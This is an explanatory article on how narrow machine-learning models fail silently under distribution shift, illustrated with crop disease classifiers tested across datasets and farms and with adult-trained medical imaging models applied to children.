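# Silent failure when narrow models are repurposed beyond their training domain

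## What a trained model assumes and when its failure is silent

A model fails silently when its accuracy falls without an error message, refusal or visible drop in confidence. This is a particular risk when people reuse a narrow model, one fitted to a single task on one kind of data, outside its training domain. The training domain is the population, place, equipment and labelling practice behind the training data. When someone moves the model to another hospital, region or crop, it produces answers in the same form as before, but more of them are wrong. For example, many crop disease models do very well on tidy laboratory photographs of single leaves and much worse on photographs taken in fields.

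### Fitting a model and testing it

A developer starts with examples that each pair an input, x, with a label, y, the answer the developer takes as correct. A chest X-ray might be labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and a loan application "repaid" or "defaulted". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, perhaps a dozen in a clinical risk score and many millions in an image classifier. A training algorithm runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The result is a function, f, that turns any input of the right format into a score for each possible answer. For yes-or-no questions, the user also needs an operating threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive.

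A model can lower its training error by using anything in the input that predicts the label in the training examples, even a cue with no lasting connection to the answer, which is called a shortcut. For example, if most of the pneumonia X-rays came from one portable scanner, traces of that scanner help the model fit the data just as traces of disease do.

Scores on the training examples flatter a model, which may have fitted their accidents, so developers hold some examples back and test on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick on which machine learning turns. It rests on an assumption: training and test examples are independent draws from a single distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with answer y. The held-out score then estimates

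accuracy under P = Σ P(x, y) · [f(x) = y]

where the sum runs over all pairs and the bracket equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. A new setting has its own distribution, Q(x, y), and accuracy there is the same sum with Q in place of P. The function f is identical. Only the weights differ, so a kind of case that was rare in training, and that f gets wrong, may now be common. A held-out score of 95% is evidence about P, and about Q only as far as Q resembles P.

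### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. The usual classification starts from two equivalent ways of factorising the joint distribution, which González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, set out side by side:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The inputs differ, but a given input still has the same correct answer.
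- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Some answers become more or less frequent, but each class looks as it did.
- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes, and P(x | y) with it. The same input now has a different correct answer.

The textbook Dive into Deep Learning illustrates covariate shift with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, but the learned function f is only an approximation. It is close to the truth where training data were plentiful, and it extrapolates elsewhere.

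González and colleagues illustrate label shift with a model trained on handwritten decimal numbers and then applied to handwritten binary numbers. The zeros and ones look exactly as they did in training, but the digits two to nine never appear.

Label shift harms a model by making its probabilities wrong. Suppose half the cases in the training data were positive, and a well-fitted model gives a patient a 50% probability of being positive. The evidence in that patient's record is then equally likely whether the patient is positive or negative. At a clinic where one patient in ten is positive, Bayes's rule gives odds of 1 × (1/9), so the right probability is 10%, but the model still gives 50%. P(y | x) therefore changes under label shift, even though the meaning of the classes has not. Published definitions vary on this point. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment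 of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines label shift with P(y | x) held fixed, which agrees with the standard definition only in special cases, such as classes that never overlap.

Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input can change. The same fizzy drink is "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another, so a model that names drinks from pictures would need different answers in different states. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of a deep learning textbook, also gives job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as examples.

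Moving a model to a new setting usually mixes these kinds of shift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on census and traffic tables from one place or year, tested them on another, and split each loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed P(y | x). A model trained on Californian census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 lost 10.3 percentage points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and 89% of the loss came from changed P(y | x). People with the same recorded job and education earned different amounts in the two places. When only the mix of ages changed, within California, accuracy fell by 11.2 points and none of the loss was due to changed P(y | x), so covariate shift alone can cause a large loss. Across 169 train-test pairs with a loss above 8 points, changed P(y | x) accounted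 for more than half of the loss in 87% of pairs (the paper's introduction gives 80%). A 2025 revision of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers 8 datasets and again finds that changed P(y | x) is the most prevalent kind of shift.

Those are all tables, which leave out a lot of information. Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in images, where the picture mostly determines the label, unless the labelling is noisy. Medical labelling often is. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a test in which seven expert radiologists judged 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. The labels recorded as correct can therefore differ between hospitals with different readers.

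The way inputs are recorded can also change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If recorded listening drops, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Alternatively, a faulty database join may have filled in zeros for active users, who are no more likely to leave than before. The inputs shift identically in both cases, but the correct predictions differ. The right remedy also depends on the cause of the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction designed for label shift can badly damage a model's probabilities when the real cause is covariate shift.

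### Measures of performance

How much a shift hurts depends on the performance measure. The table uses counts from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. At a 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones.

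| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the model flags | 414/434 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged | 296/460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged cases that are true cases | 414/578 = 72% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random true case scores above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | 0.91 |
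| Macro-F1 | F1 combines PPV and sensitivity (their harmonic mean); macro-F1 averages it over the classes, each counting equally | (0.82 + 0.76)/2 = 0.79 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | 23% more cancers than predicted |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91. But every woman would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. A model can therefore keep its AUROC in a new setting while its probabilities mislead everyone who acts on them.

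PPV, by contrast, depends on how common the disease is. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. If sensitivity and specificity stayed at the values in the table, PPV would be 48% in the first group and 23% in the second. About three in four alarms in the second group would be false, even though neither the model nor the appearance of tumours had changed. Pure label shift like this is probably rare. In the study itself, AUROC was also lower outside the oncology centres, ranging from 0.85 to 0.93 across the models, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres.

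### Internal, external and local validation

Whichever measure is used, the result depends on the data used to compute it. Internal validation estimates performance for the population that supplied the training data, often by splitting one dataset at random. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, say it is a misnomer to call the two halves independent, as authors often do, because both come from the same source. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explain that a random split can preserve the same artefact in both parts, in which case a shortcut based on it improves measured performance as much in testing as in training.

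A hip fracture model had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test split of X-rays. That result did not show that the AUROC would fall to 0.52, close to guessing, when the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and hospital details such as the scanner model.

External validation tests a finished model on data from a setting that contributed nothing to its training. Many medical authors also include tests on later patients from the same hospital, which they call temporal validation. External validation is much harder to pass by accident, but passing at one site does not show that the model will work at the next. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range in a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted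 deaths could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.23 and 1.89, so the model might predict about four times the true number of deaths or only about half.

Local validation is external validation on data from the site where the model will be used. Van Calster and colleagues recommend it before any site adopts a model. Of these tests, only local validation samples Q directly.

### What makes a failure silent

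Ordinary software often fails visibly. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter on machine learning systems, contrasts server crashes and error messages with a diagnostic model that keeps producing wrong classifications. A conventional program stops when it reaches a state that its programmers or the operating system treat as illegal, such as a missing file or a division by zero. Almost no input is illegal for a classifier. A photograph of a shoe is a grid of numbers, just like a photograph of a leaf, so the classifier can compute a result for either.

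Four conditions together keep the resulting errors out of sight.

- The model always returns an answer. A classifier with ten diseases on its list assigns one of the ten to a leaf with an eleventh.
- Its confidence does not fall. Most classifiers pass their scores through softmax, a function that rescales them to add up to one, and the top share can stay high on inputs unlike anything in the training data.
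- Correct answers arrive late or never. Leest and colleagues give the examples of fraud, which may surface only with a later chargeback, and loan default, which takes months. Sometimes the model's own output prevents the answer from arriving: an employer sees the job performance of the applicants it hired and learns nothing about those it turned away.
- Users have no independent check. A clinic without an eye specialist has the most reason to adopt a model that reads retinal photographs, and nobody there can tell when it misreads one.

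If any one of these conditions is missing, someone has a chance to notice the failure. A specialist who reads the same images will start to disagree with the model, and comparing forecasts with next-day outcomes would reveal a bad forecaster within weeks.

Late or missing labels are the hardest condition to work around. If P(x) is the same in both settings and only P(y | x) has changed, the new inputs are statistically indistinguishable from the old ones. So are the model's outputs and its confidence, because f computes them from the inputs alone. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal this change, known as concept shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shifts in foundation models for tabular data, lists it as undetectable without test labels.

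Inputs can also change visibly without reducing accuracy. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), a model that predicts hospital readmission lost accuracy when it was moved from general patients to heart failure patients. Nearly every input variable had shifted significantly, but most contributed little or nothing to the drop in accuracy. An input shift is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a silent failure.

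### Reuse and drift

Much of the writing on deployed models concerns drift, a slow change in the setting where a model already works. Whether a change comes with time, place or patient group is largely separate from whether it is covariate, label or concept shift, according to lecture notes in the University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift*. Drift can be silent too. EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death in heart surgery, predicted 5.6% mortality in Great Britain and Ireland at the start of a study that ran from 2001 to 2011, when actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and actual mortality was 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so anyone who monitored only how well it ranked patients by risk would have missed the growing overestimate.

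But drift can be seen in a site's own records. The hospitals had years of predictions and outcomes to compare, and the gap between them widened gradually. When a model is reused in a new domain, the whole gap can be there on the first day. The new site has no earlier period of good performance to compare with, and the only recorded score comes from somewhere else.

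## Crop disease models in new fields, regions and crops

That first-day gap can be large for crop disease classifiers. Many are trained on PlantVillage, a public collection of about 54,300 leaf photographs from 14 crops. Each of its 38 classes pairs a crop with a condition, such as "tomato, late blight" or "apple, healthy". *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) cites a survey in which 67 of 160 studies used PlantVillage. Classifiers usually score above 98% on held-out PlantVillage photographs.

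### How a leaf classifier learns a shortcut

Noyan (2022) reports in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* that the photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with a single camera, in sun or under cloud. Suppose they photographed the tomato leaves with late blight on a cloudy morning and the healthy ones on a sunny afternoon. The two sets of pictures would then differ in brightness as well as in disease.

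Brightness is easier to learn than blight lesions, because it affects every pixel of every picture, while lesions vary in size, shape and position. Once brightness separates most of the pictures, learning to recognise lesions can reduce the training error only a little further. Held-out pictures from a random split share the brightness cue, so testing on them will not reveal that the model relies on it.

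The light in a farmer's field depends on the weather. Dim light still raises the model's score for blight, so the model may label a healthy leaf under cloud "late blight". This is covariate shift, because an expert would give the leaf the same label in any light.

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) reported an early example in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*. Their best network scored 99.35% on held-out PlantVillage pictures, but only 31.4% on 121 pictures they gathered from online sources such as agricultural extension services. Random guessing among 38 classes would give 2.6%, but that is a low baseline because growers know which crop they planted. When the researchers supplied the crop and kept only crops with at least two classes, accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 27.3% for guessing.

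The network in the outside test was trained on pictures with the background removed, and it scored 99.24% on held-out pictures of that kind. It therefore cannot have relied on PlantVillage's backgrounds, although clutter in the new pictures may have caused errors. Mohanty and colleagues concluded that more, and more varied, data would be enough to raise accuracy substantially. Noyan was less sure, because if the way the pictures were taken is correlated with the labels, more pictures taken in the same way will have the same bias.

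### Classifiers that see only the background

To measure the bias, Noyan kept only eight pixels from each PlantVillage picture, at the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. These pixels record the background colour and the light, but nothing about disease. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, still correctly classified 49.0% of the held-out pictures among 38 classes. Guessing would be right 2.6% of the time if the classes were equal in size, but they vary, so the true guessing rate is somewhat higher, though still far below 49%. As a control, Noyan ran the same procedure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, and accuracy was 11.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

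This proves that the cue is available, but not that a network relies on it when it can also see the leaf. Molhi and colleagues came closer to testing reliance, using 20,638 PlantVillage pictures in 15 classes. They trained a network on the original pictures, then on an equal mix of originals, leaves on black and leaves on random backgrounds, so that the background would stop predicting the label. The final model scored 98.97% on original pictures, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone.

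The paper compares the last figure with a chance rate of 6.7%. But the largest class holds 3,209 of the pictures, so a model that always predicted it would score about 15.5%. The masks were also crude and sometimes left the outline of the leaf in the "background" pictures. The background signal remaining after this training was therefore probably small.

The leaf itself can also contain shortcuts, because focus, light and the camera's colours affect it as much as they affect the background. Noyan reduced each picture to a single number for its blur and trained a classifier on that number alone. It scored 11.7% with whole pictures, 10.8% with backgrounds only and 10.0% with leaves only. This is weak evidence because the classes are unequal in size, but removing the background made almost no difference to the score.

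Adding pictures carelessly can create a new shortcut. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, of which 28 contained only laboratory pictures and 18 only field pictures. A network trained on it can rule out many classes by detecting whether a picture was taken in a laboratory or a field.

### Moving between collections

PlantDoc is the usual outside test for PlantVillage models. It has 2,569 images with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026), Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues combined PlantDoc and PlantVillage with four other collections, from Ghana, Uganda, Tanzania and India, into a benchmark of 167,427 images. It covers 18 crops and 56 classes, including one healthy class per crop. They set aside a fifth of each collection for testing and trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on different parts of the rest.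 The table gives macro-F1 for disease, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training pictures | Tested on PlantVillage | Tested on PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 98.91 | 11.46 |
| PlantDoc | 31.87 | 57.37 |
| All six collections | 96.60 | 37.93 |

Macro-F1 for naming the crop also fell, from 99.39 on PlantVillage to 23.29 on PlantDoc. This part of the failure need not be silent, because a grower would notice if an app called tomatoes grapes. An app that asks the grower to name the crop first removes this warning but still makes many of the disease errors, judging by Mohanty and colleagues' 47.8%.

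Training on PlantDoc and testing on PlantVillage worked better than the reverse, even though PlantDoc is about one-twentieth the size. Nalwanga and colleagues suggest that a network trained on messy pictures learns features that partly carry over to clean ones. Clean pictures of single leaves may also just be easier to classify.

They describe the pooled result as a partial recovery, from 11.46 to 37.93. However, the pool included PlantDoc's own training pictures, so PlantDoc was no longer an unseen collection. A model trained on PlantDoc alone scored 57.37 on the same test pictures. PlantDoc made up only about 1.5% of the pool, which may be one reason the pooled model did worse.

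Another reason may be the scoring, because macro-F1 can count a class as zero if the model predicts it but the test set lacks it. This seems to have affected the benchmark's results for single crops. One pooled model scored 98.87 on PlantVillage overall but only 64.60 on PlantVillage corn. PlantVillage has four of the benchmark's six corn classes, so a nearly perfect model would score about 65 if the two missing classes counted as zero. The same effect could lower the PlantDoc scores, especially for a pooled model that can predict any of 56 classes.

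Plain accuracy, which does not have this problem, also collapses. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained three networks on PlantVillage and tested them on 252 PlantDoc pictures. Accuracy fell from 99.67% to 26.98% for ResNet-18 and from 99.77% to 28.57% for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. Their own much smaller network fell from 98.88% to 13.10%. So the collapse is real, though its size depends on the measure and the network.

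Nalwanga and colleagues also tried a model that first identifies the crop and then chooses among that crop's diseases. With pooled training, it scored 1.7 to 4.9 points higher than the ordinary model in most of the collections. They conclude that data coverage matters more than model design. However, their benchmark can't separate the effects of region and photography, because PlantVillage and PlantDoc differ in both.

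Pictures from the target area can help much more than this. For *Bridging the Domain Gap* (2026), Abraham, Adeniyi and colleagues collected 1,742 photographs around Ibadan in Nigeria, with dust, glare and soil clutter. Two-step fine-tuning raised accuracy from 34.69% to 97.96% on tomato and from 52.42% to 98.39% on cassava. However, if the test pictures came from the same collection rounds as the training pictures, these scores have the same weakness as PlantVillage's 99%. Testing on photographs from other farms and another season would show whether the accuracy holds there.

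### Testing the causes on Bangladeshi rice

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) held crop and country fixed and varied the suspected causes of the drop. The study used 5,419 photographs of rice leaves in three collections, one taken in an indoor studio against a white background and two taken in fields. Paul trained three types of convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers, on each collection and tested them on the other two.

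Macro-F1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) averaged 0.719 within a collection and 0.436 between collections. The real gap is probably larger, because the tests between collections used only the two or three classes that both shared. Guessing gives about 0.5 with two equally common classes and about 0.33 with three, so 0.436 is close to chance. However, the field-trained models were weak even within their own collections, scoring only 0.62 and 0.64, compared with 0.90 for the studio-trained ones.

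Paul first used an automatic segmentation model to black out everything but the leaf. Macro-F1 between collections rose by an average of 0.066 over 36 paired comparisons (p = 0.062, just short of the usual threshold for significance). A simpler method based on colour raised it by 0.040. Taken at face value, the larger gain closes less than a quarter of the gap.

Strong augmentation did about as well and more consistently, raising macro-F1 by 0.070 and helping in 15 of 18 comparisons. Augmentation randomly flips, rotates and recolours the training pictures so that orientation and tint stop predicting the class. This improvement is the study's firmest result, but the paper lists the same transformations for its ordinary training runs, so it is unclear how the strong augmentation differed.

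The type of network made little difference. Paul fitted a simple classifier to features from DINOv2, a transformer (a newer design than convolutional networks) trained on unlabelled images. The classifier scored 0.721 within collections and 0.451 between them, almost the same as the convolutional networks.

Paul also tried adaptive batch normalisation, an easy fix that needs no labels. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages and variances from the training data. The method replaces these with values from the new data, which should cancel a general change in light or colour. But the averages also depend on how common each disease is. If one collection has far more tungro, a viral disease, than another, rescaling removes some of the difference caused by disease along with the difference caused by lighting.

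The results fit that explanation. Macro-F1 fell by 0.119 with ResNet50, the deepest of the three networks, and by 0.060 with EfficientNet-B0. MobileNetV2 gained 0.013 on average, although the paper calls the harm uniform. The harm tended to be greater where the class frequencies of the two collections differed more (rank correlation 0.62). The last section's warning about corrections therefore also applies in reverse, since a remedy for covariate shift can do damage when there is also label shift.

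Heatmaps from the two studies give conflicting evidence about whether the networks relied on the background. Both studies used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the predicted class. In the PlantDoc examples that Ho-Lam and Nguyen display, more than 80% of the highlighting fell outside the leaf, even for some correct answers. They conclude that the networks had partly learned to recognise the conditions in which the photos were taken. Paul measured highlighting near the picture's borders for 12 predictions and found slightly more of it in the correct ones (p = 0.46). In 11 of the 12, the borders received less highlighting than they would have if it were spread evenly across the picture.

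Neither set of heatmaps is large enough to settle the question. Ho-Lam and Nguyen base their claim on a few displayed pictures and one training run, and they call their measure qualitative. The measure also lacks a baseline, which it needs because even an evenly spread heatmap would fall mostly outside the leaf in a photograph that is mostly background. Paul's measure accounts for this, but it covers only 12 predictions and uses the border as a rough stand-in for the background.

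The masking experiment deserves more weight than either, because it changes the picture and measures the effect on the score. Its 36 comparisons are not fully independent, because they reuse the same six pairs of collections, three networks and two training runs. They suggest that background matters somewhat, as Ho-Lam and Nguyen believe, but that most of the drop comes from something else. Light, camera, class frequencies and the way symptoms look in each place could all contribute, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

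### Crops and diseases that are not on the list

In the tests described so far, researchers scored models only on classes that the training data also contained. Paul used only shared classes, and Ho-Lam and Nguyen matched 27 PlantDoc classes to classes in PlantVillage. But a farmer may photograph a plant that belongs to none of the training classes. PlantVillage contains no cassava, for example, so a classifier trained on it can only give a cassava leaf one of 38 wrong labels.

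Removing every shortcut would not help here, because the model has no class for the correct answer. This can also happen with crops in the training data. PlantVillage's only orange class is huanglongbing (citrus greening), a serious disease, so a classifier that correctly recognises a healthy orange leaf as orange must report citrus greening. Soybean, blueberry and raspberry have only a "healthy" class, so a model that recognises a diseased soybean leaf as soybean will label it healthy. A model that identifies the crop first, like Nalwanga and colleagues' second design, will always make these errors when it gets the crop right.

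A model that can detect nothing isn't forced to pick a diagnosis, but the app still has to tell the user what "nothing detected" means. An early cassava app described in Scientific American's *Protecting Cassava from Disease?* reported that the leaf was healthy. Under that rule, a leaf with a disease that isn't on the model's list can be reported as healthy.

### A cassava app tested on farms

All the evidence above comes from benchmarks, in which researchers ran models on stored photographs, some of them taken on farms. PlantVillage Nuru, a free phone app, has been tested on living plants. Penn State University developed it with partners including the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA). The app works offline and looks for two viral diseases of cassava, mosaic disease and brown streak disease, and for green mite damage.

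Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019), in *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, trained an early version of their model on 2,415 pictures from experimental fields in Bagamoyo, on the Tanzanian coast. They chose the pictures with the most severe symptoms, hoping the model would also recognise milder ones. For the field test, also in Tanzania, an expert picked 120 diseased leaves, half with mild symptoms and half with pronounced ones.

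| Test pictures | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, pronounced symptoms | 94.0 | 67.6 | 0.79 |
| Field, pronounced symptoms | 91.9 | 39.3 | 0.54 |
| Field, mild symptoms | 75.0 | 16.8 | 0.26 |

When the model reported a disease on a leaf with pronounced symptoms, it was nearly as likely to be right in the field as in the held-out test (precision, or PPV). But it missed many more diseased leaflets (recall, or sensitivity), and for mild symptoms it missed about five out of six. When the model misses a disease, the farmer sees no sign of the error. The model was weakest at early detection, where an app could be most useful. The researchers also made conditions favourable by wiping the leaves and shading them with an umbrella on sunny days.

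Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, tested the app on 50 plants that cassava experts had diagnosed. When the app checked single leaves, its diagnosis matched the experts' for 59% of leaves from plants with mosaic disease, 56% for mite damage and 21% for brown streak. Some of those leaves had no symptoms, because brown streak shows mostly on lower leaves and mite damage on upper ones. When the app checked three upper and three lower leaves per plant, agreement rose to 93%, 93% and 73%, and the developers built this six-leaf routine into the app. The six-leaf comparison covered only the three conditions, so it does not measure how often checking six leaves of a healthy plant would produce a false alarm.

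In the same study, the researchers tested the effect of the camera by pointing different phones at 170 leaf pictures displayed on a laptop screen. With the 2018 version of the app, accuracy ranged from 30% on a Samsung Galaxy 4 to 54% on a Huawei P10. The pictures, labels and model were identical, so the difference came from the phones or from how they captured the screen. With the 2020 version, accuracy was 62% to 68% across five phones. Accuracy on the Tecno Camon CM, the only phone model used in both rounds, rose from 34% to 68%, so newer phones cannot explain the whole improvement.

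These scores are well below a benchmark's 99%, but a farmer's alternative to the app is whatever other advice is available. Researchers trained in cassava diseases scored 86% on the same pictures, trained extension officers (government farm advisers) 49% and trained farmers 23%. A model that has lost a lot of accuracy can still be better than the local alternative. The comparison could easily go the other way for another crop or country, which is a reason to measure accuracy where the model will be used.

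Both the training pictures and the 170 test pictures came from coastal Tanzania, so even this study gives little evidence of how the app performs in new regions. Extension officers and farmers also used the app for two weeks in Busia County, Kenya, near the Ugandan border, but Mrisho and colleagues measured how well these users recognised symptoms afterwards, not how often the app was right on Kenyan plants.

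### What developers checked when the apps expanded

Nuru nevertheless spread quickly. According to CGIAR's *PlantVillage Nuru*, a project timeline from the global network of agricultural research centres, a potato model went to 1,000 farmers in India in October 2018, with a plan to reach 200,000 within two years. It also says that the FAO had used the fall armyworm tool in 66 countries. In 2020 the team began work to bring the app to West and Central Africa. When the pandemic stopped travel that year, the developers trained models on existing pictures taken for other purposes, and the timeline notes that the quality varied.

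The International Potato Center reports that potato blight was added to the Nuru app in late 2021 and sweetpotato viruses by March 2022. The Center promotes the app to farmers in Kenya and Tanzania, but some of the potato pictures in the app's database came from Peru, according to a catalogue record by Gamboa, Kreuze and Andrade-Piedra.

In these accounts, CGIAR and the International Potato Center give accuracy results only for cassava, although CGIAR calls the Indian potato model accurate and field-tested and the Center refers to "repeated field evaluations". The Center cites the 65% figure from Tanzania and adds that the app has improved since. A CGIAR announcement of the potato model cites the finding that Nuru beat extension agents and farmers on cassava. That finding does not directly show how well the app works on potatoes, because the pictures, symptoms and classes are all different.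 The developers may well have good unpublished figures, but a farmer or ministry relying on these accounts could not know how often the app diagnoses potatoes correctly.

Nuru has one safeguard that could make its failures less silent. IITA scientists receive the picture, location and confidence score for each diagnosis through an online portal and can check it. In Cambodia, this led an IITA expert to identify cassava mosaic disease in a province that previously had only unconfirmed reports. The portal offers an independent check that most isolated users lack, but only if the phone eventually connects and an expert has time to look. CGIAR does not report how many diagnoses the experts reviewed or overturned.

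The PlantwisePlus Blog, run by the agricultural organisation CABI, has published test results for a rival app, Plantix. They come from an 18-month project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to improve the app's diagnosis of 19 diseases of six crops. The teams collected 52,000 local pictures for training, and experts then tested the app on 900 cases from the 2019 monsoon season. It was right in just over 51%. After the team adjusted the app's confidence setting so that it could list up to three diseases, the right one came first in 75% of cases and was missing from the list in 20%. Some diseases, such as foot and collar rot in peanut, proved poorly suited to diagnosis from a photograph.

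## Medical image models applied to children and other new patient groups

The crop classifiers failed mostly because the pictures had changed, since a diseased leaf is diseased in any field. When a medical model built for adults is used on children, the correct answer can change too. Radiologists judge heart size on a chest X-ray by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, give the normal range as below 50% for adults and below 60% for newborns. A ratio of 55% therefore indicates an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in an adult but is normal in a newborn.

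A model that measures the cardiothoracic ratio perfectly, but has learned from adults to report cardiomegaly at 50% or more, will report disease in a healthy newborn whose ratio is in that range. This is an example of concept shift, because the model reads the image correctly but applies a threshold that doesn't hold for newborns. Shin and colleagues report the case of a three-month-old boy with a ratio of 50%, which is normal at his age. Software built for adults gave him a cardiomegaly score of 56 out of 100, far above its operating threshold of 15.

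Whether this counts as concept shift depends on the model's input. If the input is only the ratio, no single rule can be right for both groups. But a whole X-ray also shows that the patient is a baby, so a model trained on all ages could learn a different limit for each group. A model trained only on adults has no examples from which to learn the limit for babies, so the failure can be fixed by training on enough X-rays of children.

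### Cardiomegaly classifiers on healthy children

Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) measured the effect across ages in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*. They trained a cardiomegaly classifier on each of four mostly adult X-ray collections, two from the United States, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. They set each classifier's operating threshold on images from its own collection, then ran all four on X-rays of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a Vietnamese children's hospital. Any report of cardiomegaly in these children was a false positive.

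Younger children had higher false positive rates, whichever dataset the classifier was trained on. After the researchers rescaled the rates to make the classifiers comparable, the correlation with age was -0.928, where -1 would be a perfect straight-line decrease. Among healthy adults, the rate showed no consistent trend with age.

The correlation measures how regular the trend is, not how many children would get a false diagnosis. All the children came from one hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain a trend among them. The false positive rate in young children stayed high even after the researchers adjusted the contrast of the children's images to match the adults'. This would be expected if the main problem is anatomy rather than the look of the image.

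The heart ratio may not be the only cause. Young children have a large thymus, a gland in front of the heart. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* that software built for adults can mistake the gland's shadow for an enlarged heart. This would also produce more false positives at younger ages. The experiment used only healthy children, so it could not measure how often the classifiers miss real heart disease.

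Developers have few images of children to help them fix these problems. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 180 public datasets of medical images. In the 117 that gave enough information about age, 4,558 of 489,743 patients (0.9%) were children, whereas children accounted for 4% of imaging examinations in seven US health systems in 2016. The datasets held 47 adult X-rays for every child X-ray and 302 adult CT scans for every child CT scan. A single collection for estimating bone age supplied 70% of the child X-rays, and it contains hand X-rays but no chest X-rays. Eight datasets that repackaged older collections left out the ages recorded in the originals, so their users can't tell how many of the patients are children.

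### Twenty studies, and why lung nodules fare worst

Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, searched for every published test of an unmodified adult imaging model on children. They found 20 studies, covering 16 groups of children, and reported a loss of performance in all but two. The models usually performed worst on the youngest children. One program that outlines the lungs on X-rays scored 95.4% in adults on a measure of overlap with the correct outline. It scored 93.8% at ages 11 to 17, 83.2% at ages 2 to 10 and 36.8% below age 2.

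The pattern is less consistent than "all but two" suggests. Many of the studies did not test adults themselves, so the review compares their results in children with figures published elsewhere, sometimes by the vendor. Laborie and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss might have appeared at any new hospital. The two exceptions they discuss are a program that outlines organs in the head and neck and one that classifies thyroid nodules. By their own figures, a third program, which maps brain regions, also did better on children (0.82) than on adults (0.72). A different thyroid program kept its sensitivity in young patients, but its specificity was 36%, compared with 52% in adults. The type of task is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular product will transfer.

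Performance fell most in finding lung nodules, small round spots that can be cancer. In one study from the review, Hardie and colleagues ran two detectors on CT scans of 59 patients aged 4 to 17. The older design, which used features its developers had chosen by hand, found 83.9% of nodules in adults and 68.4% in children. The deep-learning detector found 95.5% in adults and 53.1% in children. A hospital choosing between them on adult results would have picked the deep-learning detector, which missed nearly half of the children's nodules.

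Nodule size explains part of this. The children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm across and the adults' 11.0 mm, so a typical child's nodule had about an eighth of the volume. Small nodules are hard to find in anyone. A detector that finds most large nodules and few small ones will find a smaller share of children's nodules, even if it performs equally well on nodules of the same size in both groups. This is covariate shift, because nodule sizes differ between the groups while the definition of a nodule stays the same.

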